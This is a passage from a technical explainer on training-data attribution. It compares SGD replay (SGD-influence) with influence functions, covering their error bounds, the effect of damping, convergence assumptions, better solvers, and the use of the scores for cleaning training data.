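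The plus sign inside the root follows from the proof and also appears in the conference version by Hara and colleagues, although it looks like a misprint. When $\lambda=\Lambda$, the curvature is constant and the estimate is exact, yet the formula gives $2h(\lambda)$. In the three-step run, the first example changes the final parameter by 0.081 and the estimate has no error, but the bound is 0.162. With a minus sign, the bound would be zero.

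A minus sign would give a correct bound for a model with one parameter, where the true and estimated gaps always point the same way. With more parameters, the lemma does not imply the bound with either sign. The published proof requires the inner product of the two gaps to be at least $-h(\Lambda)^2$. The lemma limits their lengths but not the angle between them, so the argument establishes only the trivial bound.

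For losses that are not convex, Hara and colleagues assume that no gradient is longer than $G$, that the curvature is at most $\Lambda$ and that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L$. The learning rate is constant and proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt T$. Theorem 6 then gives

$$\|e_T\|\le\frac{e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}\,\gamma^2TG^2L}{\Lambda}$$

The bound is zero when $L$ is zero, as it should be for quadratic losses. The exponential appears because the proof assumes that every step multiplies the error by the largest possible factor, $1+\eta\Lambda$. That factor also requires the curvature to be at least $-\Lambda$, a condition missing from the theorem.

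With a learning rate of 0.05, a largest curvature of 10 and 100 steps, the stretching factor is $(1+0.05\times10)^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$. Along a direction whose curvature is 10, each step actually halves the error, so 100 steps would leave about $8\times10^{-31}$ of it. Hara's MNIST classifier was trained at the same learning rate for about 15,600 steps, and a largest curvature of 10 would then give a stretching factor with more than 2,700 digits.

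The proof also limits the gap to $2\eta GT$, the farthest apart two runs could get if they had no batches in common. So the bound doesn't depend on the batch size or the removed example's own gradient, although these determine the gap's initial size. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hara and colleagues pointed out that the bound becomes loose as $T$ grows, and another wrote that Theorem 6 was not useful.

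Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps:

$$\|e_T\|\le\tfrac{32}{3}\,G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}$$

It rests on these assumptions:

- The learning rate at step $t$ is $C/\sqrt{Tt}$.
- The curvature at step $t$ is at most $\Lambda/\sqrt t$, so it falls as training continues.
- The Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L$.
- No example's gradient is longer than $G$.

The paper justifies the falling curvature by earlier experiments, but the citation is blank. The proof also counts one gradient per step, although the paper's updates sum the gradients in a batch, so $C$ has to include the batch size.

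The bound relies mostly on the learning-rate schedule, whose rates add up to at most $2C$ however many steps there are. With $C=5$ and 10,000 steps, the rate falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 and the sum is about 10, while a constant rate of 0.05 would add up to 500. With a million steps, the schedule would start at 0.005. A longer run under this schedule takes smaller steps and doesn't move the parameters any further, so the bound doesn't cover a run that continues training at its usual learning rate.

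The bound is also large. With $C=5$ and $\Lambda=10$, the exponential is about $5\times10^{21}$. An earlier line of the proof has a sharper factor, which would be 100 for 10,000 steps, but the bound would still be about $130{,}000\,G^2L$. A user can't tell from any of these results whether to trust a particular score, so the useful evidence comes from experiments.

### Measured error by learning rate and remaining steps

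Another reviewer of Hara's paper asked how the accuracy of the estimates changed as training proceeded. Deng and colleagues give the most direct answer. For a small fully connected network trained with AdamW, they split the absolute error of the SGD-based estimate into three parts:

- Optimizer mismatch is the amount by which the error falls after switching to the AdamW formula.
- Update-estimation error is the part of the remaining error due to the wrong parameter difference. It is the size of the inner product between the query vector and the difference between the true and estimated gaps.
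- The residual is whatever is left, including rounding and the linear approximation of the test loss.

These parts add up to the total by definition. The mismatch can be negative when an example's SGD-based score is closer to the truth, so the split is more informative about averages than about single examples. Update estimation accounted for nearly all of the error that remained after matching the optimizer.

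The researchers then measured the length of the error vector and the rank correlation within each batch, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. On both the fully connected network and a convolutional one, the error was larger at higher learning rates throughout training, and it fell as fewer steps remained. For examples used in the last few steps, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three rates.

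Over the full 78-step run, the fully connected network's average correlation fell from 0.948 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 0.043 at 0.01. Lowering the learning rate below 0.00001 did not further improve the convolutional network's correlation.

The GPT-2 results also show the effect of run length. With batches of 32 and three epochs, training takes 48 steps on 512 passages and 96 steps on 1,024. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the AdamW-influence scores and the results of retraining, for 256-token passages.

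| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| 0.00005 | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| 0.00001 | 0.810 | 0.785 |

Doubling the number of steps hardly changes the correlation at the lowest learning rate but halves it at the highest. The 48-step run at 0.0001 and the 96-step run at 0.00005 have about the same total learning rate, but their correlations are 0.672 and 0.471. The number of steps therefore seems to matter even when the total learning rate is about the same, although each correlation comes from only 50 removed examples.

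Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but their outer products and masks probably contribute too. An approximate Hessian in the recursion gives a curvature mismatch that remains even when the gap is small, so each step adds an error proportional to the gap instead of its square. This error also builds up with more steps.

### Predicting the error of a single score

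The researchers also derived a proxy for the size of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. Ignoring constants, the new error that step $t$ adds to parameter $i$ under AdamW is about

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\hat\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{(H_t\hat\delta_t)_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

Here $\hat v_{t,i}$ is AdamW's bias-corrected average of squared gradients for that parameter. The term with $\|\hat\delta_t\|^2$ comes from the changing curvature of the loss and also appears under plain SGD. The other term comes from AdamW's division by the average of squared gradients. Both terms grow with the square of the gap, as in the SGD recursion.

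The researchers computed the proxy for all 4,992 training examples on each of the two MNIST networks, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, and compared it with the error measured by retraining. The Spearman correlation was between 0.83 and 0.89 in all four settings. Part of this correlation may be easy to predict, since examples with large gradients and many remaining steps should have large errors anyway. The paper doesn't compare the proxy with a simpler predictor, such as the gradient's length multiplied by the number of remaining steps.

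The proxy predicts absolute error, so it can be high for an influential example whose score is accurate in relative terms. Dividing the proxy by the length of the estimated gap would better show which scores to distrust. The version the researchers tested also adds up the errors introduced at each step without propagating them through later steps. This is reasonable when the propagation factors are close to the identity, but it leaves out the amplification that makes long runs difficult.

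Deng and colleagues put the extra computation at one Hessian-vector product per step. That appears to be the figure for a single example, because the proxy needs the example's gap at every later step and the backward sweep gives only the final gap. With exact Hessian-vector products, retraining without the example would take less computation and give the true answer. The proxy makes more sense when stored, compressed gradients replace the Hessian.

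### Runs that drift apart

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence estimates and concluded that four could be repaired. The fifth is that the final parameters change in proportion to an example's weight, at least for small changes in that weight. They derive the same propagation through later updates as Hara and colleagues, and point out that the resulting derivative can keep growing with the number of steps. TracIn's formula implies that the parameter change grows linearly with the number of steps when the learning rate is constant, but they found that it grew faster in their experiments.

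They then prove an upper limit on how far apart the original and altered runs can get, using Gronwall's lemma, which turns a limit on the growth per step into an exponential limit on the total. In their tests on ResNet and on BERT, a language model, this limit was close to the actual growth. The estimates predicted the parameter changes for a while and then became less accurate, even when training was deterministic, so fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. They conclude that influence estimates can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general.

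Their altered runs change an example's weight throughout training. Deleting an example from a single step creates a smaller initial gap, but the same later updates can amplify it. If the gap grows exponentially, at 0.5% per step, and the estimate fails once the gap reaches a certain size, making the initial gap ten times smaller delays the failure by only about 460 steps. The backward vector of the arithmetic model in the *MathaMAGICal* tests grew at about that rate, and the model trained for more than 30,000 steps.

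Once the runs have drifted far apart, we may learn little about an example even from an exact answer. In the two-minimum case, removing the example moved the final parameter by almost −2 because it left the parameter on the other side of 0. Any other change that did the same, such as a large enough rounding error or the removal of a different example, would have had almost the same effect. For a long pretraining run, it is more meaningful to measure an example's effect by the end of a short window, or its average effect over many runs.

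### Warning signs

A user can check for these problems before relying on the scores:

- Carry the gaps of a few early examples forward through the run and plot their lengths. If a gap grows to several times its starting size, its score is doubtful, even if the gap shrinks again later.
- Record the length of the backward vector at every step. Growth of 0.45% per step doubles it about every 150 steps. A stable length is not proof of accuracy, as the two-minimum case shows.
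- Estimate the largest and most negative curvature at several checkpoints, using repeated Hessian-vector products. The gap can grow if the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2. It can also grow substantially if the learning rate times the size of the most negative curvature, added up over the remaining steps, is well above 1.
- Retrain once without an example and once with its weight doubled. If the linear approximation holds, the two changes are equal and opposite. In the two-minimum case, after 40 steps, removal changes the parameter by −1.10 and doubling changes it by about +0.25, while the estimate gives −0.58 and +0.58.
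- Group the retraining tests by the number of steps that remained after each example. A good overall correlation can come mostly from late examples and hide a failure on early ones.

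## Why the method suits models that have not converged

Replay loses accuracy over long runs in which later updates amplify small differences. The main alternative, the influence function, assumes that training has reached a minimum of the training loss, but neural networks rarely reach one. Developers usually stop training when validation error is lowest, so Hara and colleagues wanted a measure that is defined at every training step.

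### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the influence function from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimize it. Now give $z_j$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new minimum is at $\hat\theta+\Delta$. The gradient is zero there too:

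$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

A first-order Taylor approximation around $\hat\theta$, with $H$ as the Hessian of $R$, gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)\approx0$$

This drops a term that contains both $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum. Multiplying the rest by the inverse of $H$ gives $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$, so

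$$\hat\theta^{-j}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$$

For the squared loss on the examples 4, 2 and 4, the minimum is their average, 3.33. At that point, the gradient for one of the 4s is −0.67 and the curvature is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the number of examples gives −0.22 as the estimated change in the minimum from removing that 4. Removing it actually moves the minimum to 3, a change of −0.33. The estimate is a third too small because the dropped term contains the removed example's own curvature, which is a third of the total. With 1,000 similar examples, the estimate would be 0.1% too small.

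The formula works well when its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST images with a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex. They took one misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, then retrained the model without each of these in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

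### Where the derivation fails

Suppose training stops at $\theta_T$, before the minimum. The gradient $\nabla R(\theta_T)$ is then not zero, and solving the same equation gives

$$\Delta\approx-H^{-1}\nabla R(\theta_T)-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_T)$$

The part with $\nabla R$ is a Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. Koh and Liang point out that this step is the same for every example, so they drop it. The remaining part estimates how removing $z_j$ would shift the minimum that training was approaching, not the point where training stopped.

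This is why the influence function gave −0.33 for either 4 in the small run on 4, 2 and 4, which stopped at 3. Removing either 4 moves the minimum by that amount, from 3.33 to 3, but would have moved the run's stopping point by a different amount.

The inverse may also not exist. If the loss has zero curvature in some direction, the equation $H\Delta=-\epsilon\nabla\ell$ has no solution when the example's gradient has a component in that direction, and infinitely many when it doesn't. Such directions are common in networks with more parameters than training examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes this as one of two conceptual problems with applying the classical formula to modern networks.

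When the loss has negative curvature along a direction, the equation has a solution, but it is a peak of the loss along that direction. Removing an example shifts the peak one way, while gradient descent without the example would move the parameter the other way, so the formula gives the wrong sign.

Influence functions, like replay, need second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which consists of two straight lines and so has no curvature except at the kink. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When they used a smooth curve close to the hinge loss for the influence calculation only, the Pearson correlation between the predicted effects and those found by retraining was 0.95, and a much smoother curve still gave 0.91. The same substitution might help when replaying a network with ReLU units.

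### What replay uses instead

The replay estimate only multiplies vectors by $I-\eta_tH_t$, which is possible whether the curvature is positive, zero or negative. It does not need the gradient to be zero, and it does not invert the Hessian. The result describes the model at the step where training stopped, whether or not the model had converged.

Replay can also handle training in stages, such as pretraining on one dataset and then fine-tuning on another. Bae and colleagues note that an influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. This is often false after fine-tuning, because the model has forgotten part of the first dataset. The formula also can't estimate the effect of removing a document from only one stage.

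### The limit that links the two estimates

The two estimates agree in a simple case. Suppose the Hessian $H$ and the example's gradient $g$ stay constant, the learning rate is $\eta$, and every step uses the whole dataset, so that $z_j$ contributes $\frac{\eta}{N}g$ each time. Hara's sum over $T$ steps is then

$$\delta_T\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\bigl[I+(I-\eta H)+\dots+(I-\eta H)^{T-1}\bigr]g$$

Multiplying the bracket by $\eta H$, which is the same as $I-(I-\eta H)$, cancels everything except the two ends and leaves $I-(I-\eta H)^T$. If $H$ has an inverse, this gives

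$$\delta_T\approx\frac1N\bigl(I-(I-\eta H)^T\bigr)H^{-1}g$$

When every curvature is positive and below $2/\eta$, the power $(I-\eta H)^T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and the replay estimate approaches the influence function. SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, applies this formula to each segment of a training run.

Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, replay multiplies the gradient by $(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T)/\lambda$, while the influence function multiplies it by $1/\lambda$. Both also divide by $N$. The table gives these factors for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps. The last two columns show the influence function after adding a constant, called damping, to every curvature.

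| Curvature | Replay | Influence function | With damping of 0.1 | With damping of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 10 | undefined | 10 | 1.0 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | −100 | 11.1 | 1.01 |
| −0.2 | 31.2 | −5 | −10 | 1.25 |

The two estimates agree where the curvature is 1, because 100 steps reach the minimum along that direction. Where the curvature is 0.0001, those steps cover only 0.1% of the distance, so the influence function is 1,000 times too large. Its scores then depend almost entirely on the flattest directions, where training has barely started. Hara and colleagues found that such small curvatures, which are eigenvalues of the Hessian, sometimes made the formula numerically unstable.

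With longer training, the replay weight approaches the influence function's weight in directions of positive curvature, and it does so sooner where the curvature is larger. After 10,000 steps, both weights are 100 where the curvature is 0.01, but where it is 0.0001 the replay weight is only about 950, compared with 10,000 for the influence function. Where the curvature is −0.01, the replay weight has grown to about 2.2 million, while the influence function's weight is still −100. Neither number is much use there, since the linear approximation behind replay would have failed long before.

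The formula also shows why influence functions ignore the order of the data. In a one-epoch run, each example appears at a single step, and averaging the replay estimate over every position it could have had gives the same series, and so the same formula. Suppose there are 100 examples in batches of one, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Replay multiplies the last example's gradient by 0.1 and the first one's by about 0.000003. The influence function multiplies both by 0.01, which is about the average over all positions but is wrong for these two examples.

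Hara and colleagues relate replay to influence functions differently in an appendix. They compute $H^{-1}g$ with SGD, which gives a product of factors like those in replay plus a remainder proportional to the learning rate. They ignore the remainder when the learning rate is small, but it builds up with every step. With a curvature of 0.5, a gradient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the correct answer is 2, and after 100 steps the product is 0.006 and the remainder is 1.988. The influence function therefore corresponds to the sum of the products, not to any single product.

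### Damping as a substitute for stopping early

The column with damping 0.1 is close to the replay column because $0.1 = 1/(\eta T)$. Along a flat direction, replay adds up $T$ steps of size $\eta$, giving a weight of $\eta T$. The damped formula with damping $c$ gives a weight of $1/c$ there, so the two match when $c=1/(\eta T)$. Along steep directions, the damping has little effect. For curvatures between 0 and 10, the damped weight is never more than about 23% below the replay weight.

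If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates replaces $\eta T$. Hara's MNIST classifier was trained for about 15,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, so its matching constant would be about 0.0013. A constant that suits one model can therefore be far too large for another.

Even with damping, the formula uses only one Hessian and the gradient at the final model, so it misses an effect that an example had early in training if the model later fitted that example well. It also fails when a negative curvature exceeds the damping in magnitude, as the last row of the table shows. To avoid negative curvatures, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix described earlier, which has none if the loss is convex in the model's outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) still does this and adds damping.

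### Was the 2019 baseline fair?

Hara and colleagues used a damping of 1.0 in the baseline influence function for their neural networks. They trained those networks for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the setting in the table, so the damping that matches replay would have been 0.1. With damping of 1.0, the weight at a curvature of 0.01 is only twice the weight at a curvature of 1, while in replay it is 9.5 times as large. The baseline therefore corrected too little for curvature, and its scores were closer to plain inner products of gradients.

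A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hara and colleagues asked whether the comparison was fair and whether a badly chosen damping constant could explain the large gap on MNIST. The constant is 0.1 in the review but 1.0 in the paper. The reviewer also suspected that Koh and Liang had meant damping only as a remedy for numerical instability, not for non-convex losses. In fact, Koh and Liang introduced it to handle Hessians with negative eigenvalues, though they used a constant of 0.01.

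Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the test covered only the 100 images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, so it could not show whether the method missed other influential images. They also retrained from the final parameters for another 30,000 steps instead of starting over, which favors a method that describes small changes around the final model.

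Incomplete convergence may also explain part of the gap on logistic regression, where the loss is convex and the influence function should do well. For the newsgroup posts, Hara's learning rates add up to only about 0.39 over the run. Even along a direction with a curvature of 1, the parameters would have covered only about a third of the distance to the minimum. The influence function baseline estimated how the minimum would move, but the model was still far from it.

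A better constant would probably have strengthened the baseline, but it is unlikely to have closed the gap for neural networks. In the Bergson comparison described earlier, a more modern influence function was far less accurate than the exact derivative through the run.

### A different quantity that influence functions estimate well

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the usual test compares influence functions with the wrong thing. They split the difference between the estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

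- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a change around the final model, while retraining starts from the initial parameters and may reach a different minimum.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the final parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises because more training changes an unfinished model even when nothing is removed.
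- The linearization error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

The run on 4, 2 and 4 shows the non-convergence gap. If we continue training from 3 without one of the 4s, the parameter stays at 3, the average of 2 and 4. With all three examples it would have risen to 3.33, so the removal lowered the end point by 0.33, even though it seems to have had no effect. The researchers consider the effect of extra training a nuisance and want to exclude it.

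They therefore define a new training objective, whose solution they call the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta_T)-\frac1N\ell(z_j;\theta)+\frac c2\|\theta-\theta_T\|^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the final model's prediction. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two. Minimizing the objective makes the model worse on $z_j$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to the final model's.

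Without the term for $z_j$, the final parameters exactly minimize this objective, even if training stopped early. The curvature there is the Gauss–Newton matrix plus the damping, which is always positive definite. Both conditions that fail for the original loss therefore hold for this objective, so the damped formula gives the exact first-order effect of the $z_j$ term on its minimum.

To test this, the researchers removed 20 random examples from each network's training data, one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlation on MNIST between the influence function's predicted changes in test loss and three kinds of measured change.

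| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final model | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.44 in either direction, so none of the correlations with retraining from scratch differs clearly from zero. The estimates agree much more closely with the new objective, but this is partly by design, since only linearization and solver errors can make them differ from it. It is more informative that these two errors were small in several kinds of network. In a small language model trained for 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest part of the difference between the estimates and retraining.

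More training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

The 2022 work by Bae and colleagues gives influence functions a sound definition for models that have not converged. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopts this definition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a classical answer to the poor results of the original formula. The definition is useful for finding examples that the final model depends on, but it doesn't describe what the model would have been if it had never trained on an example, because it starts from a model that has already learned from that example.

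### Better solvers

Some of the poor results came from computing the inverse Hessian inaccurately. One of Koh and Liang's two methods repeats the update $v\leftarrow u+(I-H)v$, which converges to $H^{-1}u$ when the curvatures are between 0 and 2. This is like replaying an imaginary run in which every step is taken at the final model. Stopping after $k$ steps has the same effect as damping of about $1/k$, and real networks can need thousands of steps.

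EK-FAC avoids the repetition by approximating the Gauss–Newton matrix separately for each layer, in a form that is easy to invert. It takes much less computation, but extra computation can't make it more accurate.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in a method called ASTRA. With $G$ as the Gauss–Newton matrix, estimated from a fresh batch at each step, $P$ as the EK-FAC approximation of it, $c$ as the damping and $\alpha$ as the step size, the update is

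$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha(P+cI)^{-1}\bigl[(G+cI)v-u\bigr]$$

When ASTRA starts from $v=0$ with a step size of 1, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer and later steps correct it. For example, if the true curvature is 0.0001, EK-FAC estimates it as 0.0002, and there is no damping, then the correct weight is 10,000. ASTRA gives 5,000 after one step and about 9,990 after ten, while the plain update would take about 69,000 steps to get as close. On real networks, ASTRA took hundreds of steps.

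In many of the tests, ASTRA's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. Averaging the scores over models trained with different seeds often raised the correlation to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. So an influence function may look unreliable only because its solver is poor.

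The experiments also showed that directions of low curvature were essential for accurate scores. Heavy damping suppresses these directions, and a solver reaches them last. In a long run, training has had time to move along them, so the right amount of damping is small and the solver has to run for longer. Even a better solver can't recover the order of the data, because the inverse it computes still describes only the final model.

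### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the influence function from the replay recursion. They prove that if SGD runs indefinitely and settles at a local minimum, the replay estimate approaches the influence function plus a component along directions of zero curvature. The loss doesn't have to be convex or have only one minimum. When the Hessian has no inverse, the theorem uses a pseudoinverse, which gives directions of zero curvature a weight of zero.

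The theorem has other conditions:

- The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate proportional to $1/t$ meets this condition, but a constant rate and the $1/\sqrt t$ schedule in Hara's logistic regressions do not.
- At the minimum, the example's gradient must have no component along flat directions, or the replay estimate would grow without limit.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima can't be arbitrarily close to zero.
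- Near a minimum, training must converge quickly enough.

If training settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, the researchers expect the replay estimate to diverge. The result therefore justifies influence functions for non-convex models that have converged, but not for models whose training stopped early.

The test of the theorem used a small regression problem of predicting concrete strength. The correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher at lower learning rates. The flat component had almost no effect on the predictions. Both results come from comparing one estimate with another, and a large language model trained for one epoch is much further from the limit.

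Another of their theorems treats the final parameters as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution rather than as the result of SGD. Models with lower loss are more likely under this distribution. When it concentrates on the lowest-loss models, shifting each model by its influence function is close to the best way to turn draws from the original distribution into draws from the distribution for training without the example. This supports using the formula to describe the example's effect across many possible runs, but real training doesn't sample from exactly a Boltzmann distribution.

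### An average over runs or the recorded run

On the distributional account, a low correlation in a retraining test may mean that the measurement is noisy, not that the estimate of the average effect is wrong. One example usually matters much less than the random seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this argument about influence functions, and it also applies to the near-zero correlations for retraining from scratch if those runs differed in anything besides the removal.

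An example's average influence over training runs is the better target for decisions about future models, such as whether to license a collection of books. If training comes close to convergence, influence functions averaged over several seeds are a reasonable choice, and computing them requires only the final models.

For short training runs, it is safer to replay several runs and average the scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used replay on the concrete data to predict the distribution of models retrained on a smaller dataset. They shifted the outcome of each training run by its own replay estimate. The predicted distribution was closer to that of the retrained models than the original models' distribution was, in both average and overall shape.

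Analyzing the recorded run is better for questions about one existing set of parameters or about when the model saw particular data, such as which fine-tuning batch made a checkpoint worse, or whether a document from pretraining still affects a fine-tuned model. An influence function can't answer these questions even with a perfect solver, but replay can if the run is short enough, or its learning rate low enough, for the linear approximation to hold.

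## Using the scores to clean or select training data

Hara and colleagues intended SGD-influence for data cleaning, in which a developer deletes the examples with the most harmful scores and trains again. Developers can also use scores of this kind to choose examples during training.

### The cleaning procedure

Cleaning a dataset takes six steps:

1. Set aside a random part of the training data as a validation set.
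2. Train on the rest and record the run.
3. Average the gradients of the validation loss at the final parameters, and use the result as the query vector for the backward pass.
4. Sort the training examples by score. The most negative scores belong to the examples whose removal should lower the validation loss the most.
5. Remove the $m$ most negative examples and retrain.
6. Measure the error on test data that played no part in the scoring.

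Step 6 needs separate data because removing examples that raise the loss on particular validation images will probably help more on those images than on new ones. Choosing $m$ also needs separate data, so a developer can split the validation set, score with one half and use the other to pick the best $m$. The conference version of the paper by Hara and colleagues refers to an appendix on choosing this number. Suzuki and colleagues used the test images to find their MNIST peak, at 5,000 deletions, so the accuracy there is probably a slight overestimate.

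The validation set also determines what counts as harmful. If it contains no examples of some rare kind, training examples of that kind can only look useless or harmful. If many of its labels are wrong in the same way, training examples that share the mistake will look helpful.

### Hara's cleaning experiment

Hara and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, using the training settings described earlier. They held out 10,000 random images for validation, which left 50,000 MNIST or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training. They measured the error on each dataset's standard 10,000 test images and repeated the experiment 30 times with different random splits.

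They compared full replay and last-epoch replay with four other ways of choosing images to remove:

- Influence functions, computed with the method of Koh and Liang.
- An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They trained it on the validation set and removed the training images it reconstructed worst.
- An isolation forest, which looks for points that random splits of the data separate easily. They applied it to the trained classifier's internal features.
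- Random removal.

Both versions of replay lowered the test error by a statistically significant amount and did better than influence functions, the only other method with a significant improvement. With 100 images removed, the test error fell in 25 of 30 runs on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. If cleaning had no effect and the runs were independent coin flips, 25 or more successes would happen about once in 6,000 tries. The runs are not fully independent, because they draw on the same images and use the same test set, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

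The gains on MNIST were small in absolute terms. Hara and colleagues plot the average error on a scale from 0.7% to 1.1%, a difference of 40 test images. The CIFAR-10 scale runs from 15% to 19%, so there was more room for improvement.

The autoencoder tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds. Removing them did not help, although they look like obvious outliers. Replay picked images with confusing shapes or backgrounds. An unusual image is harmful only if training on it worsens the model's other predictions, and an outlier detector does not measure this effect.

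### How many images to remove

The paper by Hara and colleagues is ambiguous about how many images could be removed with a significant improvement. It says that, for both datasets, "the proposed method and its approximate version" gave significant improvements for 10 to 1,000 and 10 to 100 removed images, "respectively". The grammatical reading is that full replay gave significant improvements for 10 to 1,000 removals and last-epoch replay for 10 to 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

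The ranges could also refer to the datasets, in which case both methods work for up to 1,000 removals on MNIST and up to 100 on CIFAR-10. The sentence doesn't list the datasets in order, which counts against this reading. But the researchers also conclude that the two methods performed comparably well, which would be an odd summary if one method worked for up to ten times as many removals as the other. The results for 10 to 100 removals are significant on either reading.

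The best number of examples to remove also depends on the training setup. Suzuki and colleagues found a peak far above both ranges, but they used a different network, smaller batches and a kind of score that takes less compute. Removing examples by score raised accuracy at every batch size they tried between 32 and 256, while removing examples at random brought no significant improvement.

Random removal is an important control when $m$ is large. Hara's counterfactual run still divides by the old batch size, so deleting 10% of the images also makes the average update about 10% smaller, which might change the test error whichever images are missing. Randomly deleting the same number of images shrinks the updates just as much, so any remaining difference in test error must come from the choice of images.

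### Retraining everything or only the last epoch

Hara and colleagues retrained in two ways. One left the selected images out of all 20 epochs. The other left them out of only the last epoch, which takes a twentieth of the compute if training starts from a saved state. The main results come from this second version, and the researchers report that it works well. They give the results of full retraining in an appendix, where they also report that the error fell after cleaning.

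How the model is retrained affects the comparison between the two kinds of replay. Last-epoch replay estimates the effect of deleting an image from the last epoch, which is what the main experiment does. Full replay estimates the effect of deleting it from every epoch, which the main experiment doesn't measure. The researchers conclude that replaying one epoch is enough in practice. That conclusion is well supported for someone who also retrains only the last epoch, but the main experiment can't establish it for someone who retrains from scratch.

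Last-epoch retraining is also no use to someone who needs a model that never trained on the deleted images.

### Removing a group

Each score estimates the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others. To clean the data, Hara and colleagues want to find a subset whose removal improves the model, and they choose the examples with the worst individual scores. This method ignores how the removals interact.

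One problem is overshooting. Suppose a model's only parameter is 0.1 above the value that minimizes the validation loss, and the loss is half the squared distance from that value. Suppose 300 training examples each push the parameter up by 0.001, and these effects add up exactly. Each example has a score of −0.0001.

| Examples removed | Sum of the scores | True change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|
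| 50 | −0.005 | −0.00375 |
| 100 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| 200 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 300 | −0.030 | +0.015 |

Removing 100 examples gives the best model, and removing all 300 gives a worse model than removing none. A negative score is therefore not enough reason to delete an example, and the sum of the scores is a poor way to decide how many to delete.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose two identical mislabelled documents are the only training data that affect some parameter, and both pull it from 0 toward 1. With batches of one, a learning rate of 0.1 and 40 epochs, the parameter ends at 0.9998 with both copies, 0.985 with one and 0 with neither. Removing either copy alone lowers the parameter by only about 0.015, so even exact leave-one-out scores would make both documents look nearly harmless.

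A developer can reduce both problems by removing a small group of examples, retraining, rescoring the rest and repeating. Each round takes another training run and another backward pass. Working in rounds prevents overshooting if the developer stops when the error on separate data stops falling. It helps with duplicates only if an early round removes one copy, so it is better to look for duplicates before scoring and treat each set of copies as one unit.

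### Inspecting examples or deleting them

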